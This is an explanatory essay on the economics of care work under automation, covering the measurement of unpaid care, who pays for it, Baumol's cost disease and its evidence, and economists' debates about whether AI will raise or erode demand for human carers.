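# Care work and automation: how AI changes the cost, the jobs and the value of caregiving

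## What care work is, who does it and who pays

Care work meets the physical, emotional and developmental needs of other people, including children, older people, and people who are ill or disabled. Some carers are paid and work in nurseries, nursing homes, hospitals and private homes. Others are unpaid and mostly look after their own relatives. The need for care is growing as populations age. *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People* (Fetterolf, Elder and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that the number of Americans who need help with daily activities will triple by 2050. Meanwhile, AI and robots are taking over tasks elsewhere in the economy. They might replace carers, help them, or change what their work is worth. Which of these happens depends a good deal on factors that predate AI, such as what carers do and who pays them.

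Care can be direct or indirect. Direct care happens person to person and includes feeding, bathing, comforting and teaching a child to read. Indirect care is the work that makes direct care possible, such as cooking, cleaning, shopping and paperwork. Most carers do both, often within the same hour. Home health and personal care aides, for example, help ill, disabled or elderly clients with daily life. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*, lists bathing and dressing among their duties, but also laundry, vacuuming, grocery shopping, booking transport and keeping records. The distinction matters for automation because many people would mind who or what bathes them, while few mind whether a person or a machine washes their sheets.

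### The third-person test and the production boundary

Unpaid care is hard to measure because no payment is recorded and it is hard to separate work from family life. The economist Margaret Reid proposed the standard test in 1934, which counts an activity as work if the household could have hired a third person to do it. Payne's *Recommendations for the effective measurement of unpaid household services*, a guidance note for the bodies that oversee the world's national accounts, adopts a 1977 wording by Hawrylyshyn. An unpaid service counts as work if someone hired on the market could provide it "without changing their utility to the members of the household". Changing the dressing on a father's leg therefore counts, but sleeping does not, because nobody can do it on another person's behalf.

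The clause about utility is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a child who wants her mother does not get quite the same thing from a nanny. Payne counts childcare as passing the test because a market for it exists, and statisticians can observe hours and wages but not satisfaction. That is reasonable for keeping accounts, but it doesn't settle whether a substitute provides the same thing. That question also arises when the third person is a machine, since a robot could pass the test for laundry but fail it for company.

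Time diaries don't normally record the time a carer spends on call. A parent asleep down the hall from a toddler cannot leave the house, and a babysitter would expect to be paid for the same night. Payne recommends that statisticians include this supervisory care and report it separately from active care. Including or excluding it can greatly change the total for unpaid care.

Work that passes the test still does not enter GDP. The production boundary in national accounts separates activity that statisticians count in GDP from activity they leave out, and unpaid household services fall outside it. The OECD's *Including unpaid household activities* lists exceptions for food that families grow for themselves, housing that owner-occupiers in effect provide to themselves, and paid domestic staff.

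The last exception produces a well-known oddity. Suppose a parent who looks after a two-year-old at home takes an office job and hires a nanny for 40 hours a week at $20 an hour. GDP now includes the nanny's $41,600 a year and whatever the parent produces at the office. Only the office work is new, since the child was already getting those 40 hours of care a week from the parent.

This distorts national growth figures. Coyle (2026), in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age*, points out that official growth in Britain and the United States in the 1970s and 1980s rose partly because more married women moved into paid work. She adds that digital technology has mostly moved activity from paid to unpaid work, as people took over their own banking and travel booking. Care could shift the same way. If a daughter stops using a care agency and looks after her mother herself with the help of a monitoring system,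 GDP falls, though the mother may be no worse off.

The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook, left the production boundary roughly where it was. A United Nations draft chapter for the revision still places unpaid household service work outside that boundary. According to *Time-use and economic activity* (2025), a discussion paper critical of the outcome, the new rules recommend "extended accounts" that put a price on household production alongside the main figures.

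### How many people do it

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, counts 381 million care jobs worldwide, about 11.5 percent of all employment, according to an ILO text reproduced in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 ILO Study Guide* (2025). The ILO's definition includes education and healthcare, so the total covers teachers and surgeons as well as nursery staff. *If It’s About Care, It’s About Domestic Workers* (2025), from the International Domestic Workers Federation (IDWF), puts the number of domestic workers, many of whom look after children or elderly people, at over 75 million, 76 percent of them women.

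The ILO estimates that women also do more than three quarters of the world's unpaid care, averaging 4 hours and 25 minutes a day. *Invisible Yet Indispensable*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, estimates that women do 2.5 times as many hours as men, which would put their share closer to 70%. The global total is usually given as about 16 billion hours a day. UN Women's *What is unpaid care work and how does it power the economy* (2025) attributes all of those hours to women and girls, but the figure is probably the total for both sexes. At 4 hours and 25 minutes each, it would take about 3.6 billion women and girls to supply 16 billion hours, which is nearly every female alive, including infants.

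These hours keep people out of paid work. UN DESA's *Unpaid care work prevents 708 million women from participating* reports ILO estimates from 125 countries that care responsibilities kept 708 million women and 40 million men outside the labour force in 2023. The ILO's statistical brief (2024) notes that unpaid care was already the main reason women gave for being outside the labour force in 2018. Men mostly gave education, sickness or disability.

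Paid care work in the United States is easy to count roughly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), put private employment in health care and social assistance at a preliminary 24.0 million in October 2026, about 15 percent of all nonfarm jobs. The sector had added about 519,000 jobs in a year, while the whole economy added about 885,000. But the sector is broader than care work, since it includes 5.8 million hospital jobs and a million in dentists' offices. Nursing and residential facilities had 3.5 million jobs and home health care services had 1.9 million. Child care services had 1.1 million, slightly fewer than a year before.

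Counting by occupation shows more clearly who does the hands-on work. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counted 4.3 million home health and personal care aides in May 2025, more than in any other occupation in the country. The true number is higher because the survey leaves out aides who are self-employed or work directly for a private household. Aides' median pay was $17.21 an hour, compared with $24.51 for all occupations. Part of that gap is a care penalty, meaning that carers earn less than otherwise similar workers in other jobs.

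The number of unpaid caregivers is much less certain. The usual figure of 63 million family caregivers, nearly one American adult in four, comes from a survey of 6,858 caregivers by AARP, an organization for people over 50, and the National Alliance for Caregiving. AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America’s 63 million Family Caregivers* (2025) summarizes the survey. It covers anyone who in the past year gave ongoing care to an adult, or to a child with a complex medical condition or disability, but excludes ordinary parenting. The 63 million include 11.2 million who receive some compensation, in some cases through public programs that pay relatives for care. When a daughter enrolls in one of these programs, the care she gives her mother moves inside the production boundary, even if the care itself stays the same.

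Official time-use data yield a smaller number. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* found 38.2 million people providing unpaid eldercare in 2023–24. On a given day, 28 percent of them did some, for an average of 3.9 hours, which comes to roughly 15 billion hours a year. AARP's *Economic Value of Family Caregiving Reaches $1 Trillion Dollars Annually* (2026) puts the total at 49.5 billion hours, worth $1.01 trillion at $20.41 an hour. At the same wage, the time-use hours are worth about $310 billion, so the trillion-dollar estimate is much less certain than the headline suggests. Part of the gap arises because AARP includes care for younger disabled adults, while the bureau counts only care for conditions related to aging. Different treatment of on-call hours may explain more of it.

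### Who pays

Families contribute first, mostly by giving their time. They also spend money on care, and AARP estimates that the average caregiver spends roughly $7,200 a year out of pocket. When relatives cannot do everything, the family may hire a carer directly or through an agency, and someone else usually pays part of the bill. Fetterolf and colleagues note that government generally pays part of the cost of older people's care, through social insurance or public pensions.

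A public payer is a government or social insurance fund that buys care and sets or limits its price. In the United States, the main public payer for long-term care is Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, which the states run with federal money. Its influence is clearest in New York, where it pays for most home care. The state had 623,000 aides in May 2024, or 171 for every 1,000 residents aged 65 or over, the highest rate in the country, according to the Empire Center's *Health workforce jumps by another 10 percent*. Other insurance covers less long-term care than many families expect. Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65, pays for hospitals, doctors and some nursing at home, but not for years of help with washing and dressing. Ordinary private health policies rarely cover that help either, and few people buy separate long-term care insurance.

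Hiring a full-time aide privately at the median wage costs about $35,800 a year before any agency fee or payroll tax. The median full-time American worker earns about $51,000 before tax, so one who hired a full-time aide for a parent would spend 70 percent of their gross pay, even though aides are badly paid. Round-the-clock care at the same wage would cost around $150,000 a year. Childcare is cheaper per child because one worker can look after several children at once, while a frail person living alone needs their own carer.

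Care is also harder to pay for because people often need it when they have little money. Parents need childcare when they are young and their earnings are low, and a small child cannot borrow against a future salary. Old people often need the most help after they have stopped earning and spent their savings. Medicaid covers those who are poor enough, but a large group has too much money to qualify and too little to hire anyone for long. The amount of care people buy is therefore a poor measure of how much they need. Relatives make up only part of the shortfall. If a machine made an hour of care cheaper, people could buy more of it, and the number of carers might not fall.

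### Three outcomes in one working day

Economists call it substitution when a machine does a task in place of a person, and complementarity when it makes a person's work more productive or more in demand. Revaluation here means a rise in the pay, status or public funding of care relative to other work, which can happen without a machine. Fetterolf and colleagues use a similar scheme of replacement, augmentation and mediation, where mediation means that carer and client deal with each other through a device, as in a video appointment. Their terms classify a technology by what it is meant to do, while substitution and complementarity refer to its effects in use, which may differ.

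An aide who works eight hours at the median wage earns $137.68. In this example, the tasks are real but the hours spent on each are invented. She spends one hour lifting and moving clients, four and a half on washing, dressing, meals and housework, one on visit notes and scheduling, and one and a half talking and walking with clients and watching over them. One of her clients is too frail for one person to move safely, so the agency sends a second aide for the hour of lifting.

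Now the agency buys a lifting machine that one person can operate. The machine substitutes for the second aide and complements the first, who can move clients she could not have moved alone, with less risk of the back injuries that the Bureau of Labor Statistics singles out in this job. The agency decides whether the second aide loses her hour; it could keep her on to take the client outside. Somebody still has to charge the machine, clean it and settle a frightened client into the sling. Fetterolf and colleagues point to ethnographic studies in which supposedly automated systems changed people's work without removing it.

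Suppose a program that drafts visit notes cuts an aide's hour of paperwork to ten minutes. The software has substituted for 50 minutes of indirect care. The same software can have different effects depending on who controls those minutes. If the aide spends them with her clients, they get more direct care and the program has complemented her work. If the agency adds visits, each aide serves more people, and the agency needs about a tenth fewer aides unless demand grows. If the agency stops paying for the time, the aide goes home earlier and earns about $14 less.

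A publicly funded pay rise doesn't change an aide's tasks. If Medicaid raises its rates and requires agencies to pass the money on, so that the wage rises to $20 an hour, the aide earns $160 for eight hours of the same lifting and note-writing. Something like this has already happened on a modest scale, with machines playing little part. PHI (2025), a research and advocacy group for care workers, found that the median wage of home care workers rose by $3.70 an hour after inflation between 2014 and 2024, to $16.77, a gain of about 28 percent. It credits the more recent gains across the care workforce largely to state and federal money, especially during the pandemic.

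When a state raises care wages, its agencies have a stronger reason to buy machines, such as a lift that replaces a second aide. If the lift saves one aide-hour a day, it saves about $6,300 a year in wages at $17.21 an hour and $7,300 at $20.

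## Why care grows dearer as other work grows more productive

Care wages can also rise when other industries become more productive. More productive factories can pay more, so nursing homes have to raise wages to keep their aides, even if each aide looks after the same number of residents as before. The cost of looking after each resident then goes up. Economists call this the cost disease, and it is the main reason to expect care to become more expensive as machines take over work elsewhere.

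William Baumol and William Bowen, two American economists, worked out the idea in a 1966 book on the performing arts. Baumol extended it to a whole economy in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967).

### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol's model divides the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour of work grows at a steady rate, and a stagnant sector, where it doesn't grow. Baumol's examples of stagnant work were teaching, live music, hospitals and city services, but care also fits, so the two sectors here are goods and care. Wages are the only cost, and they are the same in both sectors because workers can move to whichever pays better.

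The cost of one unit of anything is then the hourly wage divided by output per hour. In goods, the wage and output per hour rise together, so the cost of a unit stays the same, but in care only the wage rises, so the cost of a unit rises with it. If goods productivity grows at rate r for t years, the price of care relative to goods is multiplied by e^(rt). The wage cancels out of this ratio, so the result holds however fast money wages rise.

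Suppose a factory worker makes four lamps an hour and earns the same as an aide. An hour of care then costs as much as four lamps. When better machinery lets the factory worker make eight, an hour of care costs as much as eight lamps, although the aide's work has not changed.

Baumol regarded equal wages in the two sectors as a simplification, since pay can differ as long as it rises together in the long run. He thought the essential premise was that technology allows steady gains in output per hour in some kinds of work but only occasional gains in others. People buying an air conditioner don't care how many hours went into making it, but in teaching or nursing, the worker's time is a large part of what people are paying for.

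Baumol's model does not determine how buyers respond to the higher price, so he considered two cases. If people keep spending the same share of their money on each sector, the stagnant sector's output shrinks relative to the other's, eventually towards nothing. He thought this had already happened to stately homes that needed a large staff. If people keep buying the two sectors' output in the same proportions, as he thought they did with education, more and more workers have to move into the stagnant sector and the whole economy grows more slowly.

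### A worked example

Suppose care starts at 20 percent of spending and goods productivity grows 2 percent a year, doubling in 35 years. The relative price of care also doubles. Care's share of spending then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between two goods when their relative price changes. At zero, they buy the two in fixed proportions whatever the price. At one, they keep the shares of spending constant, and above one, they spend a smaller share on whichever good has become more expensive.

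The ratio of care spending to goods spending starts at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Over the 35 years, it is multiplied by the factor by which care's relative price changes, raised to the power (1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity. For example, if the relative price doubles and the elasticity is 0.5, the ratio becomes 0.25 × 2^0.5, or about 0.35, so care is 26 percent of total spending.

| Elasticity of substitution | Care's share of spending after 35 years | Change in amount of care | Change in amount of goods |
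|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | +67% | +67% |
| 0.5 | 26% | +31% | +85% |
| 1 | 20% | none | +100% |
| 2 | 11% | −44% | +122% |

Because wages are the only cost, care's share of spending equals its share of workers. The table assumes a workforce of constant size and does not account for the fact that people may want proportionally more care because they are richer.

The first row shows Baumol's slowdown. With fixed proportions, the economy's growth rate equals goods productivity growth multiplied by the share of workers still making goods. Growth starts at 1.6 percent a year and falls to about 1.3 percent. If AI raised goods productivity growth to 4 percent a year, these changes would happen faster, and the relative price of care would double in about 18 years.

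The elasticity of demand probably differs between kinds of care. Someone who cannot get to the toilet alone cannot replace that help with cheaper goods, so its elasticity must be close to zero. Parents choosing between a nursery place and fewer hours at work can respond more to the price.

### Who can still afford it

Society does not have to give up any care in this example. With fixed proportions, the same workforce provides two-thirds more care and two-thirds more goods than at the start. People end up with less care only in the bottom row, where they choose to buy more goods instead. Baumol argued in his later work, including his 2012 book *The Cost Disease*, that productivity growth elsewhere makes care expensive but also supplies the money to pay for it.

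*Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) illustrates the point with a Beethoven string quartet that takes four people 40 minutes to play. Those 2.66 hours of labour were worth $3.02 at the average production wage in 1826 and $70.33 in 2010, about 23 times as much after inflation. The paper describes such services as "costlier but not less affordable", because the average worker's pay had risen by the same factor. An hour's wages bought as much of a performance as before and far more of nearly everything else.

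That is true of the average worker, but the people who need care are often not average. If aides' wages grew 2 percent a year after inflation and the median full-time American worker's grew 1 percent, the cost of a full-time aide would rise from 70 to 99 percent of that worker's gross pay in 35 years. A retired man whose pension kept up with the price of goods but not with wages could then buy half as many hours of care as at the start. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* raises the same problem for poorer households when income inequality is growing. The Cato Institute's *Why Is Childcare Expensive?* argues that, strictly speaking, most people could still afford childcare because the productivity growth that raises its price also raises their wages, but this does not hold for anyone whose wages have not risen.

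Public payers can face the same problem. Baumol's article was mainly about American cities, which spent most of their money on education, police, hospitals and social services. The cost of these services kept rising even when the level of service did not, and a city that raised taxes to pay for them risked driving away firms and residents. A one-page comment under the same title, *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1972), adds that city finances get worse if tax revenue grows more slowly than income, even when services stay the same. For example, if a care program's revenue grows 1 percent a year while wages grow 2 percent, after 35 years it can pay for 29 percent fewer hours of care. The economy could pay for the missing hours, but the program can buy them only if somebody raises the tax. Baumol concluded that cities could not solve this alone and needed federal money.

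Moving care back into the family doesn't avoid the cost either. Rushton points out in *Childcare is expensive* that a parent who stays at home gives up a wage, and that this wage is rising just as the nursery's costs are.

Feminist economists have emphasized this because most of the people who give up earnings to provide care are women. Susan Donath argued in 2000 that productivity in care cannot keep rising as it does in manufacturing. Susan Himmelweit argued in 2007 that the rising cost of people's time would put pressure on them to do less caring unless public policy supported it. The Swiss economist Mascha Madörin has applied the argument to paid and unpaid care together. *Capitalism doesn't care*, which draws on Donath, describes three ways a society can handle the cost: consumers can pay it, the state can share it out through taxes, or families and charities can take on the work. When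 families take it on, a daughter who gives up her job to provide care still bears the cost, even though it no longer appears in public budgets or GDP.

### Evidence from prices and spending

The model's most basic prediction is that prices rise fastest where productivity grows slowest. Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested this on American industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that relative prices rose in stagnant industries. The relative output of those industries fell, so buyers were not purchasing goods and services in fixed proportions. Helland and Tabarrok found the same pattern in prices across 139 American industries between 1987 and 2016.

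European data show a weaker effect. In *Productivity growth in Europe*, Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor studied 16 broad sectors between 1995 and 2020. An extra percentage point of growth in output per hour went with 0.18 points less price growth, or 0.41 points in a group of six countries that included France and Germany. In Baumol's model, it would be a full point. The more productive sectors also grew faster in money terms, so spending did not shift towards stagnant ones, and the changing mix of industries barely slowed overall growth. Europeans' behaviour was closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. But these sectors are very broad, and people may treat hotels and entertainment differently from care.

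Testing health spending is harder, because health price and productivity figures are unreliable. In 2008 Jochen Hartwig proposed a test that needs neither. It checks whether health spending grows faster when wages across the whole economy grow faster than productivity, as described in *Baumol's Cost Disease in Acute vs. Long-term Care* (Celebi, Hartwig and Sandqvist, 2024). Hartwig found that it did in OECD countries. *Does the U.S. health care sector suffer from Baumol's cost disease?* (Bates and Santerre, 2013) reports the same result for the 50 American states between 1980 and 2009. Celebi and colleagues describe the effect there as relatively minor, which they attribute to a correction that shrinks it about tenfold.

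Celebi and colleagues then separated long-term care from acute care, using data from 23 OECD countries between 1971 and 2019. When wage growth exceeded productivity growth by one percentage point, spending on long-term care grew about 0.92 points faster on average, compared with 0.69 for acute care. They describe these results as correlations, not proof of cause. The difference between the two kinds of care is less certain than the averages suggest, because their simpler models show little of it, and the test that finds it highly significant treats thousands of overlapping regressions on the same data as separate samples.

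Hartwig's test has a deeper problem. After adjusting for inflation, the quantity it relies on is the growth of labour's share of national income. In Baumol's basic model, where wages are the only cost, that share never changes. Atanda and Reed (2020), in *Not Evidence for Baumol's Cost Disease*, reran Hartwig's analysis and argue that he tested the wrong hypothesis. In their version, the same data are strong evidence against the cost disease as an explanation for rising health spending. *Is Health Care Infected by Baumol's Cost Disease?* (2018) also finds little support for the model in data from 28 OECD countries and 14 groups of American industries, once the analysis allows for the fact that unconnected economic series often rise together over time.

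*Rising health spending, new medical technology and the Baumol effect* (Pomp, 2008) takes a more direct approach, comparing health spending with productivity itself. It finds that a 1 percent rise in productivity across the economy was associated with about a 0.5 percent rise in real health spending in OECD countries. That is about half of what the model implies if people keep buying the same amount of care. Overall, the health studies are the only ones that look at long-term care directly, but they are weaker evidence than the comparisons between industries.

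American childcare prices have risen roughly as the model predicts. According to Equitable Growth's *Child care prices, inflation, and the end of federal pandemic-era aid*, they outpaced general inflation in 174 of the 240 months to 2023. The cost disease should also make childcare least affordable in high-income states, where wages are high. The Cato Institute tested this and found a correlation of 0.4, which would account for only about a sixth of the variation between states.

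Minimum wage rises give a better test of one step in the mechanism, because they raise pay at childcare centres from outside. Brown and Herbst (2024), in *Minimum Wage, Worker Quality, and Consumer Well-Being*, found that centres responded by raising prices, putting more children with each worker and taking fewer publicly subsidized children. Employment did not change. Higher wages therefore raise childcare prices, as the model assumes, though centres also find savings.

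The earlier step, that rising productivity elsewhere pushes up care wages, is less certain. Munoz and colleagues, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, found that American jobs had moved into sectors with stagnant productivity and that prices there had risen, but that real wages had not caught up in the way Baumol expected. Helland and Tabarrok's own figures show that nurses' real incomes have tripled since 1960, while those of barbers and bus drivers have hardly moved. Prices rose most in industries with both slow productivity growth and many college graduates. Most aides and nursery workers are not graduates, so part of the cost disease may have shown up as low pay for them instead of higher prices for their clients.

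### Other explanations for rising prices

Helland and Tabarrok argue that the cost disease, which they prefer to call the Baumol effect, is the best explanation for rising service prices in general. Between 1950 and 2016, adjusted for inflation, the price of American schooling and college rose more than fivefold and that of healthcare more than threefold, while the price of home appliances fell to about a seventh. Even within the car industry, the price of new cars halved while the cost of maintaining them rose by three-quarters.

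Helland and Tabarrok considered several other explanations for rising prices. The administrative share of college spending stayed near 16 percent from 1980 to 2014, which counts against the idea that colleges became expensive because they hired too many administrators. Medical malpractice payments are only about 0.12 percent of American health spending. Prices did not grow noticeably faster in industries with more federal regulation. Helland and Tabarrok also argue that people would have bought less education and health care if waste or red tape had pushed up the price, but Americans now have more teachers per student and more doctors per person than they used to.

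People might also buy more at a higher price because somebody else is paying. Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High* objects that government spending on health and education raised demand for workers and therefore their pay. Kling suggests in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered* that government has subsidized demand while restricting supply, but he also lists evidence against his own theory. Veterinary prices have risen even faster than human healthcare prices, though nobody subsidizes veterinary care. Slate Star Codex's *Followup On The Baumol Effect* (2019) disputes the claim that doctors' real incomes have tripled since 1960. The median doctor earned the equivalent of about $260,000 in 1973, and present-day estimates of average pay range from $209,000 to $299,000.

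Doctors are an unusual case, because training places and licences limit their numbers. Aides face much lower barriers to entry, so restricted supply is less likely to explain the price of home care. Public money may well have raised demand, since Medicaid buys so much home care.

The debate over childcare regulation is mostly about staffing ratios. American Experiment's *Why childcare costs are high but providers earn so little* accepts that the cost disease affects childcare but says strict limits on the number of children per worker raise costs further and hold wages down. Such limits can make childcare expensive, but they explain its yearly price increases less well, since a rule that requires one worker for every four infants adds nothing to inflation unless the state tightens it. An unchanged rule does stop a nursery from offsetting higher wages by assigning more children to each worker,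 which in effect makes infant care a stagnant sector by law.

Better quality could also push up the price. As parents get richer, some want smaller groups. A worker paid $20 an hour costs $2.50 an hour per child in a group of eight and $5 in a group of four. A statistician tracking the price of a nursery place would record a doubling, although each child also gets twice as much of the worker's time.

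### When attention is the product

Productivity in care is hard to measure because it depends on what counts as output. A nursery worker looking after four children can give each one 15 minutes of undivided attention an hour. With eight children, each gets seven and a half. The change doubles the worker's productivity if output means hours of supervision, but leaves it the same if output means attention, since the worker still has only 60 minutes an hour to give. Under the second definition, productivity can never grow, whatever technology is invented, so care is a stagnant sector.

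Baumol saw the difficulty in teaching, where people often judge quality by class size. A school with 50 pupils in each class would look efficient, but few parents would want to send their children there. Similarly, a care home that cuts its night staff raises its output per worker that week, but the harm may not appear until residents start to fall or develop bedsores.

It would be better to measure care by its results, such as whether children learn to talk or old people stay mobile, but these depend on many things besides the carer. Some of what families want, such as comfort for a dying man, leaves no result to measure. When government provides a service free, there is also no market price to indicate its value. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) notes that this makes health productivity hard to measure and that better care may not show up in the figures.

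Bad measurement can also make an industry appear to have the cost disease when it doesn't. Statisticians usually estimate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If they mistake better care for inflation, they overstate the rise in price and understate the rise in output by the same amount. The industry then appears to have high inflation and poor productivity growth, the pattern that Nordhaus and his successors looked for. Helland and Tabarrok reply that the productivity gap between manufacturing and services is too large for mismeasurement to explain. They find that the ratio of manufacturing productivity to productivity in health, education and government services rose about sixfold between 1950 and 2010. This is persuasive evidence for the broad trend, but it is less useful for judging how fast productivity has grown in nurseries or home care.

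Falling prices can also be misleading. The Century Foundation's *Still Unaffordable* warns that childcare providers may cut prices because parents cannot pay any more, and make up the difference with fewer staff or lower wages. A price index could record this as cheaper childcare.

Yet more children per worker does not always mean worse care. In Brown and Herbst's study, centres that had to pay higher wages assigned more children to each worker, but staff turnover fell and teachers' interactions with children improved. Better-paid staff who stayed longer seem to have made up for the larger groups, at least on those measures. The staffing ratio alone would not show this improvement, and could make the change look like a productivity gain without showing why it did so little harm.

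Some machines improve care without saving labour. The Show-Me Institute's *Baumol and Health Care Costs* quotes Baumol on surgical robots: "You haven't saved labor. You have done other good things". A surgeon still had to supervise the robot throughout the operation. Similarly, a hoist might spare two aides' backs but still need both of them to work it. Each aide would serve the same number of residents and the home would have to pay for the hoist, so care would have become less efficient by the usual measure.

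## What happens to care when machines can do most other work

In Baumol's model, people do the work in both sectors. AI could change that by taking over most of the work of producing goods, many services and perhaps some care. Economists who have studied this case disagree about how carers would fare. Some expect people to earn a large share of a very rich economy's income by doing what machines cannot, while others expect wages to stall at the cost of using a machine for the same work.

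### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones divide the economy into tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so plenty of one task cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. They call this a "weak link" economy because the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back total output.

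Each newly automated task lowers labour's share of income by moving income from workers to the owners of machines. But as machines become more plentiful, their output gets so much cheaper that people spend a smaller share of their money on it, which raises labour's share. With an elasticity of 0.5 and machines doing a share β of tasks, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is (β/(1 − β))² divided by the number of machines per worker.

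Suppose machines do half the tasks and there are two machines per worker. Capital then earns a third of all income. Once machines do 90 percent of tasks, capital's share stays at a third only if the number of machines per worker grows 81-fold. In that case, two-thirds of all spending goes to the tenth of tasks that people still do, each of those tasks has five times as many workers as before, and the wage is 25 times what it was.

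Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent, yet labour still earns about two-thirds of income. This result fails if automation is too fast relative to saving, because there are then too few machines to make their output cheap. It also fails if machines take over every task, because output then depends on capital alone.

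If care is among the last tasks left to people, the cost disease has its full effect, and care takes a growing share of both spending and workers. In the model, people keep these tasks only because machines cannot do them. It does not include any preference for care from a person.

### The relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes a relational sector, made up of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. It includes the work of nurses, childcare workers, teachers and therapists, but also that of baristas. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more staff per shop.

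Imas argues that automation makes ordinary goods cheap, which raises real incomes, and that as people get richer they spend a larger share of their money on relational services. If those services are also hard to automate, their relative price rises, and this cost disease adds to the shift in spending. But he thinks the relational sector would grow even if automation advanced equally fast in every sector.

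Whether care's share of spending grows or shrinks as incomes rise depends on the income elasticity of relational services such as care, which is the percentage by which demand for them rises when income rises by one percent. Suppose care takes 20 percent of spending and incomes double while relative prices stay the same. With an income elasticity of 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much care and its share rises to 28 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and its share falls to 14 percent.

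Imas takes his historical evidence from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021), which examines how 39 countries moved from farming to manufacturing and services after the Second World War. He reports that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of the change and relative prices about a quarter. In the paper's 2020 manuscript, the figure for incomes is over 73 percent of the shift in employment that the model predicts. Earlier research gave prices a larger role, partly because it used models in which the effect of income fades as countries grow richer.

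Comin and colleagues' main estimates cover only three sectors, one of which, services, includes banks and hotels as well as nurseries. When they split the sectors more finely, they found that income elasticities differ substantially within services, so the average for services is a poor guide to care.

Imas also looks at how rich households spend money now. In 2022, the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He cites Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, which found that higher-income households devote more of their spending to labour-intensive goods and services. This finding supports his argument more directly, although buyers of a labour-intensive product may not care who made it.

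Imas uses exclusivity to explain why demand for relational services should keep growing. People want things more when others want them and cannot have them, and this desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison. In an experiment he ran with Kristóf Madarász, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that a random group could not get it.

Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid on art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one. Imas concludes that AI involvement makes an object seem easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that participants paid real money and that each print was either the only copy or one of 500. He also said that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI print,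 which doesn't match the 21 percent in his essay, though in both accounts exclusivity adds more to the value of human work.

### From art prints to bathing a parent

The 44 percent is the extra people would pay to own the only copy, but the number that matters for care is the extra they would pay for a human artist. A daughter who hires an aide to bathe her mother wants someone to do it safely and kindly, preferably someone her mother knows. She does not value the bath more because a neighbor has to go without one.

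Status plays some part in childcare, since parents compete for places at certain nurseries, but toddlers are unaware of a nursery's status. When Medicaid pays for care, the buyer has no use for exclusivity.

The finding that people see AI work as reproducible may carry over better. A regular aide is hard to replace because she knows what frightens her client and how he likes his tea. But a machine could store the same facts and pass them on to the machine that replaces it, which an aide often doesn't do when she quits.

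Imas made a better argument for care when he told Patel that people value empathy and connection with another person for their own sake. He acknowledged that economists lack the data to test this. Someone would have to ask buyers of each service how much more they would pay to keep a person in one task while machines did the rest. Until then, nobody knows which jobs belong in the relational sector, or whether an aide's job is one of them.

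Society may also keep people in care jobs for reasons that have little to do with what buyers enjoy. *What will remain for people to do* distinguishes a taste for human-provided services from "moral limits" on handing certain tasks to machines. Parents and legislators may insist that an accountable adult stay in the room with a toddler, however good the machine is. That would protect the job, but it would not cause the income-driven growth in demand that Imas's argument requires.

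### New goods and the spending of the rich

Philip Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows how powerful even a mild taste for human work could be, though he then argues that it probably won't be enough. In his example, a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human work. But if L stays at one unit, human work's share of spending rises from 9 percent when K is 1 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10, because by then another machine-made good is worth almost nothing.

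He objects that machines will make new kinds of goods, not just more of the same ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Rich people's spending today shows how people with large budgets choose among existing goods, but a society that grows that rich will have other goods to choose from, and AI would help to invent them.

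Trammell draws the same lesson from Hubmer. Richer Americans favour labour-intensive products, and the country has become richer, but labour's share of income has fallen because technology kept creating new uses for capital. Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison because the relational sector also includes care, education and hospitality. He says such sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

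Trammell treats nursing as an exception, along with teaching and haircuts, because it has been hard to do with less labour. He thinks this is mainly because human hands and minds have been far more capable than any machine. If machines catch up, only being human will set nurses apart, and he doubts that this will protect many jobs.

Trammell also argues that as machine-made experiences improve, people will feel they are giving up more by spending time with each other. This applies to conversation and entertainment, but hardly to a bath, which takes up the client's time whether a person or a machine gives it. New goods could threaten care work more by reducing the need for it. A drug that prevented dementia might eliminate more hours of care than any robot. Trammell cites Yanagimoto's (2026) argument that better ways to spend time may be a big part of why people have fewer children, which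 would reduce demand for childcare too.

Imas accepts that labour's overall share of income may fall. He claims only that spending and jobs in rich countries will shift towards the relational sector, and that this will keep labour a substantial part of the economy. He is less hopeful about poor countries, many of which have built their economies on producing commodities for rich ones and may lack the rising incomes to pay for the change.

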